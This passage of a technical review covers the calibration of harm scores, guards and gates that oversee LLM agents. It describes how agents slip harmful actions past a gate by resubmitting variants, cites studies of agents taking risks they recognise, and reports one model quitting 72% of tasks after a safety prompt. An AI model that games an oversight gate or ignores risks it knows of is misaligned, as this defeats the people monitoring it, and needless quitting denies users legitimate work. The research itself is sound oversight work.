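They used these to fine-tune a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters. One part of the training loss teaches the guard to label each example as safe or unsafe. Another, the contrastive loss, makes its internal representations of the same case more alike across formats and separates them from those of other cases. The third part adjusts the guard's verdict confidence $c$. It compares $c$ with $r$, the average probability the guard gives to the correct label when it reads the same case in other formats:

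$$0.2\,\max(0,\;c-r-0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\;r-c-0.05)^2$$

The guard might label an agent's log "safe" with 95% confidence, but give the correct label, "unsafe", a probability of only 40% when it reads the same leak as a conversation. After subtracting the allowance of 0.05, its confidence is 0.5 too high, and the penalty is 0.05. If its confidence is too low by the same amount, the penalty is half as large, because the system can refer an uncertain case to a person, while a confident mistake goes unreviewed.

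This asymmetry moves confidence in both verdicts toward 50%, whereas the caution weights discussed earlier make "unsafe" more likely. It can still distort a harm score. If the guard's confidence in a "safe" verdict falls from 98% to 90%, the harm score rises from 2% to 10%, enough for a system with a threshold of 1/11 (about 9%) to block the action. The target $r$ is the guard's own probability on training cases, not an observed frequency, and it approaches 1 as the guard learns the labels of those cases.

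Pham and colleagues tested the guard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains long agent runs in a different log format. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, the guard judges whether behaviour breaks a written policy supplied with each case, and the training data contained no such policies. The table gives the ECE of the guard's verdict confidence, in percentage points.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
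|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 43.4 |
| UniGuard without its calibration loss | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 |
| With temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 | 18.5 |
| With contextual calibration | 17.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| With Thermometer | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| With its own calibration loss | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |

Before this training, the same guard had an average ECE of only 6.5 points on eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses. Good calibration on chat text is therefore almost no evidence of good calibration on agent logs.

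Temperature scaling probably did worst because the researchers fitted one temperature to synthetic cases in familiar formats, where the guard was less overconfident. Thermometer trains a second model to choose a separate temperature for each output, so it can reduce confidence more for some inputs than others. Contextual calibration, the blank-input correction described earlier, helped on all three benchmarks here, unlike in the tests on chat datasets.

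Temperature scaling can't change a verdict, yet F1 on PolicyGuardBench was 66.8 without the calibration loss and 64.7 with temperature scaling. The two results therefore seem to come from different trained models, which could account for some of the smaller differences in ECE in the table. The comparison also leaves out Platt scaling on a few labelled cases in the new format, which would be the most useful baseline for a developer.

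The guard can have a low ECE and still judge cases poorly. When Pham and colleagues removed the contrastive loss, F1 on PolicyGuardBench fell from 64.8 to 37.6, but the ECE improved from 10.0 to 8.9 points.

They also tested whether a confidence threshold carried over to the new formats. They chose the threshold using development cases in familiar formats, so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. Then they applied the same threshold to the three benchmarks.

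| Benchmark | Decided without calibration loss | F1 on those | Decided with calibration loss | F1 on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 87.5 | 73% | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 79.9 | 78% | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 41% | 85.4 | 76% | 82.3 |

With the calibration loss, the guard referred close to the planned number of cases, which makes it easier to staff a review team. But the guard without it did better on the cases it decided, and referring more cases is often the right response to an unfamiliar format. Both versions would have to decide the same share of cases for the test to show which is better at detecting its own mistakes. On PolicyGuardBench, leaving out the least confident 22% of verdicts raised the full guard's F1 only from 64.8 to 67.2.

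These tests are more relevant to agents than tests on chat text, but they measure confidence in a label, not the accuracy of a harm score. The guard also learned from synthetic examples. Half of the agent runs in its training data are unsafe, so its probability of "unsafe" would need the base-rate correction in ordinary use. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the guard is robust to new tools, policies or kinds of danger.

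### The same predictor with a new agent

Replacing the agent's model can also make old scores wrong. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, measured how this affects predictions of task success and failure. The data were 4,989 recorded runs in which ten models tried to solve the same 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

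The predictor uses decision trees. After each step, it separately estimates the probability that the run will succeed and the probability that it will fail. When either estimate reaches 95%, the predictor makes a forecast, and the run could stop there. Cao trained it on nine models, applied it to the tenth, and repeated this for each model.

Success forecasts had an average probability of 96.6% and were right 94.7% of the time. Failure forecasts were much too confident, with an average probability of 96.1% when they were right 85.4% of the time.

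Cao then corrected the forecasts for the base rate, using each new agent's actual success rate, which a developer would not know in advance. This reduced the average error in the failure forecasts from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Judging from the published counts, nearly all of the improvement came from one agent, Gemini 3 Pro, whose test runs had all succeeded. The predictor had forecast failure in 25 of those runs, and correcting for a failure rate of zero reduces their predicted probabilities of failure to zero.

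The correction reduced other large errors much less. Success forecasts for GPT-5 mini were 18.6 points too high before the correction and 14.2 after. Failure forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 were 11.1 points too high before and 10.5 after.

Cao also trained predictors on eight models at a time and applied each one to both remaining models, for all 45 possible pairs, so that two agents' errors could not differ only because they had different predictors. The median difference between two agents was small, at 1.8 points for success forecasts and 3.9 for failure forecasts. But the errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted, with medians of 13.8 and 11.1 points, whichever models were in the training data. For GPT-5 mini, the error grew with a stricter threshold, from 11.3 points at 90% to 17.0 at 97.5%.

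Some of the overconfidence may come from stopping at the first high score. Each run has about 47 scored points on average, and the first score above 95% is more likely than the others to be too high by chance. A harm monitor that blocks an action at the first high score could have the same problem. Developers should therefore check calibration when the system makes a decision, as Cao did, as well as over all steps.

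Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, neither confirmed nor ruled out the pattern. On its command-line tasks, the predictor made no success forecasts for GPT-5 mini. It made 45 failure forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6, with an error of 6.2 points and a 95% interval from −10.9 to 25.6. Cao did not test ways to recalibrate the predictor for a new agent.

### Conformal risk control

A developer who can't get accurate probabilities may still want to limit how often the system accepts a bad run. Conformal risk control uses past runs to set a threshold that does this. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies it to whole agent runs. It gives every retrieval, tool call and answer a risk score and combines these into one score for the run. The system accepts the run if this score is at most the threshold $\lambda$. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by retrieving again or asking a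 person.

For each of $n$ past runs with known results, let $R_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the threshold would have accepted the run and the run failed, and 0 otherwise. The developer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen limit. The added 1 stands for the next run, which the formula treats as an accepted failure because its result is still unknown. With 999 past runs and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine past failures. With fewer than 99 past runs, no threshold can satisfy the condition, because $1/(n+1)$ alone is more than 1%.

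Under the guarantee, the probability that the next run is both accepted and fails is at most $\alpha$, averaged over possible samples of past runs. The risk scores don't have to be calibrated, and steps within a run can depend on one another. But the past runs and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Runs from one unchanging system on the same mix of tasks usually satisfy this.

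Conformal risk control limits harm as a share of all runs, including those the system stops. If 0.5% of runs end in harm, accepting every run meets a limit of 1% on average. If the system stops 90% of runs, up to 10% of the accepted ones could end in harm without breaking the same limit. A developer who needs to know the risk of a particular action therefore still needs a harm score.

A new tool can break exchangeability. Opoku and Banahene tested the effect of drift with a scripted agent that used no language model. The agent retrieved passages, called a counting tool and checked its answers. In the second half, more tasks needed the tool and retrieval became less reliable. A threshold fixed beforehand allowed accepted failures on 22.9% of these later tasks, well above the 8% limit. In the simulations and simpler tests, the fixed threshold had stayed below the limit, probably because the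 risk scores rose along with the failures.

The full method gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, and it becomes stricter when few do. It kept accepted failures to 5.5% but intervened on 86% of the later tasks. If the 5.5% uses the paper's definition of risk, about 40% of the runs it accepted still failed.

With drift, the guarantee also becomes weaker:

$$\text{risk} \le \alpha + L\,W$$

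$W$ is the distance between the current runs and the reweighted past runs, and $L$ limits how quickly the failure rate can change with that distance. To get this bound, the developer must also aim below $\alpha$ to allow for sampling error. The live test had the equivalent of about 321 relevant past runs. With 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the allowance there would be about 11 percentage points, more than the entire 8% limit. In a separate check after a severe shift, the estimated margin for drift and sampling error was 67.5 points, so the bound ruled out very little.

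More data would not help if the link between a run's recorded features and harm changes. For example, if deletions become permanent but the recorded features stay the same, the distance $W$ can be zero while the failure rate rises. The assumption behind the bound is then false, and the developer can't tell until harms occur.

### Refitting after a tool change

When an agent gets access to a new storage service, the developer can record the outcomes of the first calls to it and fit an intercept for that tool without changing the scores for other tools. A small sample is rarely enough to fit a slope as well, because that requires harmful cases at both low and high scores.

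When harm is rare, changing the intercept multiplies all low scores by about the same factor. If the old scores for the new calls add up to $E$ expected harms and $k$ harms occur, the obvious factor is $k/E$. That would be zero if no harm has occurred yet. A more stable estimate is

$$\frac{k+a}{E+a}$$

where a larger $a$ gives more weight to the old scores. Suppose $a$ is 2 and the old scores predict 5 harms in 1,000 calls. If 12 occur, the developer should double the scores. If none occur, the scores fall to 29% of their old values instead of to zero.

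The developer needs about 10 harmful outcomes to estimate the odds within a factor of two, and about 24 to estimate them within a factor of 1.5. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen calls it takes to collect that many.

| Share of calls that end in harm | Calls for 10 harms | Calls for 24 harms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 1,200 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 4,800 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 24,000 |

The 16 labels that worked for the judges would be too few here, because at a harm rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 16 calls contains no harm 92% of the time. The developer can find more harms per label by checking a larger share of the high-scoring calls, and can then weight each call to restore the true proportions. The sample must also include low-scoring calls, since a deletion that used to be reversible may still get a low score now that it is permanent. As with blocked actions, the developer can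 get outcomes sooner by using a faithful copy of the system.

A single intercept for the tool will be wrong if only some of its functions have become riskier. For example, if deletions have become permanent but listing files is as safe as before, the intercept raises the scores for both. Separate intercepts for each function would fix this, but fitting each one requires harmful outcomes from that function. Adding the retention settings to the scorer's input may take less data, provided the scorer was trained on systems with different settings.

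After refitting, the developer can monitor the scores with a running total that starts at 1. For each allowed action with a score $p$ below one third, they multiply the total by 3 if harm follows and by $(1-3p)/(1-p)$ if not. If the scores are correct, the average multiplier is

$$3p + (1-p)\,\frac{1-3p}{1-p} = 1$$

and a result called Ville's inequality limits the probability that the total ever reaches 20 to 5%. Opoku and Banahene base an alarm for agent runs on the same inequality. If all the scores are 0.5% but the true risk is 1.5%, the total takes about 460 actions to reach 20 on average, by which time about seven harms have occurred. Harms that people report late, or never, delay the alarm further.

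For very severe harms, even seven may be too many. A developer needs about 3,000 harmless calls to show with 95% confidence that a new tool's risk of harm is below 0.1% per call. Until then, the developer can limit the damage from a wrong score by keeping the tool's deletions reversible, for example by holding deleted data for 30 days.

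## Trials with running agents: when better scores change what the agent does

Recalibrating harm scores changes what an agent does only if it changes which actions run. If a developer applies the same strictly increasing map, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, to every score and to the blocking threshold, the system blocks the same actions as before. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, apply this result to the oversight of agents and note that it also covers policies with several thresholds. A developer who chooses new thresholds after each recalibration, as in the phishing test described earlier, therefore gains almost nothing from it.

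### When a correction changes the decision

Recalibration changes decisions when the threshold stays fixed, for example because the developer set it by weighing how bad a missed harm is against how bad a needless block is. The decision also has to depend on the score. In *NEXUS*, two critical rule violations block a plan whatever its score. Moving the score thresholds changed how the monitor handled unsafe plans, but never how many it caught.

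Even when a model's scores look like probabilities, keeping harm under a limit depends on how the threshold is chosen. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* compared rules for keeping the share of bad cases among those allowed below a target. Simple rules missed the target in roughly half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for Learn Then Test, which leaves a margin for sampling error.

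Recalibration can also change which action a reviewer should check when the developer multiplies each score by the severity of the harm. Suppose a deletion has a score of 1% and a severity of 100, while an email has a score of 30% and a severity of 5. Their expected harms are 1 and 1.5, so a reviewer with time for only one would check the email. If recalibration raises the deletion's score to 3% and leaves the email's at 30%, the deletion's expected harm becomes 3, and the reviewer should check the deletion instead. Multiplying both scores by the same factor would have left the order unchanged.

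Sharing one threshold across tools causes a similar problem when their scores have different errors. If a storage tool's scores are half the true risk and an email tool's scores are double, a 2% threshold blocks deletions once their true risk reaches 4%, but blocks emails at a true risk of 1%. Correcting each tool's scores separately fixes this. It can also change how actions rank across tools, which a single correction curve for all tools can't do.

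### Adding up risk over a run

Errors too small to affect any single decision can still determine whether a long run may continue. Suppose an agent takes 50 independent steps, each with a true risk of 0.2%. The chance that at least one causes harm is

$$1 - (1-0.002)^{50} \approx 10\%$$

If the scorer gives each step 1% instead, the same formula gives a total risk of about 39%. A gate that blocks single actions with a harm probability above 1/11 allows every step in both cases. But a system that stops a run when its total risk passes 20% would stop this one at step 23 if it used the inflated scores, and would let it finish if it used the correct ones.

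The 10% figure assumes that harms at different steps are independent. If the steps share a cause of harm, such as an access token with excessive permissions, harms cluster in the same runs and fewer runs are affected. Either way, the expected number of harms per run is the sum of the steps' risks, which is 0.1, or 0.5 if calculated from the inflated scores.

### Multiplying probability by consequence

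The *CASEL* simulation tests a controller that multiplies probability by consequence. For each proposed tool call, the controller estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the call is invalid and the consequence $\hat c$ of a mistake, from 0 to 1. It can run the call, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, ask a person to approve, or abstain. It picks the option $m$ with the lowest cost:

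$$J(m) = \gamma_m\,\hat p\,\hat c + \lambda\,k(m) + \mu\,q(m)$$

Here $\gamma_m$ is the share of errors that remain after option $m$, $k(m)$ is the computation it uses and $q(m)$ is the burden on people. The simulation sets the share of remaining errors at 42% after verification and 4% after approval. In an example with $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.015$, a search and a bank transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The search has a consequence of 0.1, so the total loss is 0.02 for running it and 0.028 for verifying it, and the controller runs it. The transfer has a consequence of 0.9, so the total loss is 0.18 for running it, 0.096 for verifying it and 0.061 for asking for approval, and the controller asks for approval.

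The researchers simulated 6,000 runs of 20 actions for each of 20 random seeds. A run has a serious side effect if at least one failed action has a true consequence of 0.45 or more. All the rules in the table except the first use the same amount of computation.

| Rule | Runs with a serious side effect | Runs with no failed action | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
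| Rank by failure probability | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Rank by probability times consequence | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, uncalibrated scores | 8.2% | 47.8% | 8.4% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for each run | 11.8% | 45.8% | 4.3% |

Taking consequences into account more than halved serious side effects. The full cost formula did no better on harm than ranking actions by the product, but it needed about 30% fewer approvals.

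Calibration made a smaller difference. Uncalibrated scores raised the share of runs with a serious side effect by only 1.2 percentage points, even though calibration had removed nearly all of the ECE. This comparison probably understates the value of calibration, because the researchers adjusted the cost weights so that both versions did the same amount of checking, which is much like moving a threshold to suit the uncalibrated scores. When they halved the probability estimates in a separate test, serious side effects rose from 7.0% to 16.6%. In that test, the rival gate matched to the controller's cost also did much worse than in the main comparison, which suggests that the controller was checking too little.

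The risk budget did worse than no budget. Once a run had used up its budget, the controller used its checks on the remaining actions, even when they were nearly harmless. The theorem behind the budget also holds only if scores are never below the true expected harm. Calibrated scores are right on average, so they are often too low for particular actions, and they were too low for 54% of the actions that ran directly.

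CASEL shows which rules allocate checks well if its assumptions hold, but it used no real agent and did not measure how well the checks work. The controller never abstained, and it asked for clarification only in a stress test where 10% of actions lacked information about what the user wanted. In that test, asking cut serious side effects from 19.1% to 8.4%.

### Accurate predictions that did not prevent failure

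In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration in running agents, though their scores measured the risk of failing a task, not of causing harm. They trained a small critic model to predict failure after each step. When the predicted probability exceeded 0.6, one version of the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again, while the other added a warning. They ran both versions with and without temperature scaling. The table shows success on HotPotQA questions for the version that undid actions.

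| Agent | Temperature | Interventions per task, unscaled | Interventions per task, scaled | Success without critic | Success, unscaled | Success, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 8.81 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.27 | 2.36 | 1.74 | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1.05 | 2.78 | 2.71 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 38.5% |

Because the threshold stayed at 0.6, recalibration changed how often the system intervened. With a temperature of 8.81, a scaled score reaches 0.6 only if the original was above 0.97, which explains why interventions on GLM fell by 71%. But success rates with scaled and unscaled scores differed by at most two percentage points on these questions, less than the five points the study could reliably detect.

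The critic distinguished failures from successes very well (AUROC 0.94), yet MiniMax's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points. Nearly half of its runs ended without an answer, compared with 3% before. All the losses the researchers traced were on questions the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. Qwen, for example, immediately identified which star of "Roseanne" appears in *Scream 2*, but after three interventions it ran out of steps without answering.

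Vasudev and colleagues explain such results with three rates. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only when $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on ALFWorld household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. It could therefore help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did, and intervention raised success slightly. Perfect predictions would eliminate the ruined runs but rescue no more of the others. The researchers estimate that they would have added only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA.

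Preventing harm can be easier than preventing failure, because blocking the deletion of a database table saves the table even if the agent then gives up on its task. But needless blocks can outweigh the harm prevented. Suppose 0.5% of runs would cause harm, and a gate stops 80% of those but ruins 5% of the harmless runs. The gate is worthwhile only if one harm is worse than losing about 12 tasks.

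### Whether intervening would help

Two actions with the same risk can call for different responses. Suppose two deletions each have a 5% risk of destroying needed data. A colleague can check the backups for the first in a minute, but nobody knows where the backups for the second are. Asking a person helps only with the first, but a perfectly calibrated harm score would be 5% for both.

To study predictions of task failure, Zhang, Wan and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of points and quitting at 48%. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not reduce regret, the average value lost by not choosing the best option.

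Changing what the predictor learned helped much more. With the same inputs and type of model, predicting the value of a handover instead of the probability of failure cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The researchers then ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the model that took over. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. Handing over whenever the failure score was high meant handing over 48% of tasks and succeeding on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, so the size of the gains depends on how much the available intervention can achieve.

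*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) makes a similar argument about coding agents. A failure predictor can have a high AUROC just by recognizing difficult problems, so the paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the response it triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure.

Including harm in a controller's calculation doesn't guarantee less harm either. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller called SURE-Act to choose between asking, searching, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. It predicts task success, interaction cost and the risk of a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required authorization. On unfamiliar tasks it raised the average benchmark score of three agents by 0.02 to 0.06, but critical errors increased in every evaluation that reported them, possibly because the published training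 settings gave a critical error no more weight than a failed task. The controller did not require calibrated predictions, so we can't tell from this study whether better calibration would have helped.

### Predictive guardrails

A predictive guardrail uses a model to forecast the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in digital workflows and simulated household tasks. They compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction as advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the predictions. For digital workflows, the table gives a safety score from 0 to 100 for staying within permitted tools, resources and information flows. For household tasks, it gives the percentage of runs that succeeded and passed all safety checks.

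| Agent | Digital, none | Digital, advice | Digital, gate | Household, none | Household, advice | Household, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The gate improved the safety score of all four agents in digital workflows, but in household tasks it increased safe success only for Gemini. It also lowered task completion in digital workflows, by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Advice had little consistent effect, partly because agents often ignored it. They asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of digital runs and in at most 16% of household runs.

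The gate used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction in digital workflows, and 3.2 times as many in household tasks. Much of that token use comes from generating forecasts and revised plans. A simple numerical score can require far less computation, and *NEXUS* takes about 0.2 milliseconds per plan.

The researchers also corrupted the predictions in five ways, and some of the safety gains persisted. With Qwen, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents do not use the content of predictions faithfully. But four of the five corruptions left the risk judgment intact, so the gate could still block the same actions. Those four tests show only that blocking can work without a useful explanation.

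The remaining corruption reversed the risk judgment. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its task completion fell to 13.7. This is probably because most proposed actions were safe, so the reversed gate blocked most of them and left the agent few chances to break rules. Reports of harm-score trials therefore have to include task completion as well as safety.

The study tested risk predictions and did not test recalibration, but one case shows where calibration could matter. An agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt and recommended switching off the strip, but this was impossible in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

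If that score is a probability of harm, a threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if a needless block is more than twice as bad as a missed harm. With a threshold of 1/11, the gate would have blocked the second attempt too, unless recalibration had lowered its score from 0.45 to below 1/11. Calibration can't fix the other main problem in the study, which is that several predictors missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the current action.

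### Agents that take risks they can identify

An accurate harm score may not help if the agent doesn't act on risks it can already identify. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, built three tests from 328 simulated runs in which agents had taken a risky action. Models identified the danger more than 98% of the time when asked about a short description of the action, and 60% to 88% of the time when shown the full run. When placed in the same situation just before the risky action, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

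The gap is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. The first two tests contained only risky cases, so a model that called everything dangerous would have passed both. The researchers also selected situations in which agents had already gone wrong, which makes the third test harder than ordinary work. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and another language model judged whether their actions were safe.

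Instructions can narrow the gap without any score. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the option to quit a task. Just mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they must quit when they could not rule out negative consequences raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, but the model quit 72% of the tasks. The test scenarios were deliberately risky, so quitting that often would reduce helpfulness far more in ordinary work. A trial that gives agents calibrated scores should include a group that gets only such instructions. Otherwise, researchers could attribute the effect of a changed prompt to the scores.

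An agent that receives a score must also weigh it against how bad a mistake would be. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that giving models this information affected their decisions to escalate only when the models used extended thinking. A program outside the agent can compare a score with a threshold every time.

### A gate outside the agent

Such a gate addresses much of the concern that agents ignore risks, because it blocks an action even if the agent would have disregarded the score. Tang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in which a separate copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action and rejected risky ones. Before each review, the system rewrote the run as a short, abstract description, the form in which models recognized danger best. The share of safe results rose from 18% to 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 5% to 45% for Llama 3.1 70B. With safety instructions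 alone, the shares were 55% and 17%. This is good evidence that a model acting as a reviewer can block risky actions it would take as an agent, although the reviewer gave verdicts and critiques instead of calibrated probabilities.

The agent can still get a harmful action past the gate by trying again. Suppose each new version of the action has a 20% chance of scoring below the threshold. If the scores vary independently, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 67%. The second attempt to pour water near the power strip passed in this way, although the strip was still live. The gate can limit the problem by keeping the highest score for an action until something relevant changes, or by sending repeated proposals to a person. Calibration measured on first proposals is a poor guide to how often harm follows the versions that finally pass, so the developer should check the scores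 on those versions too.
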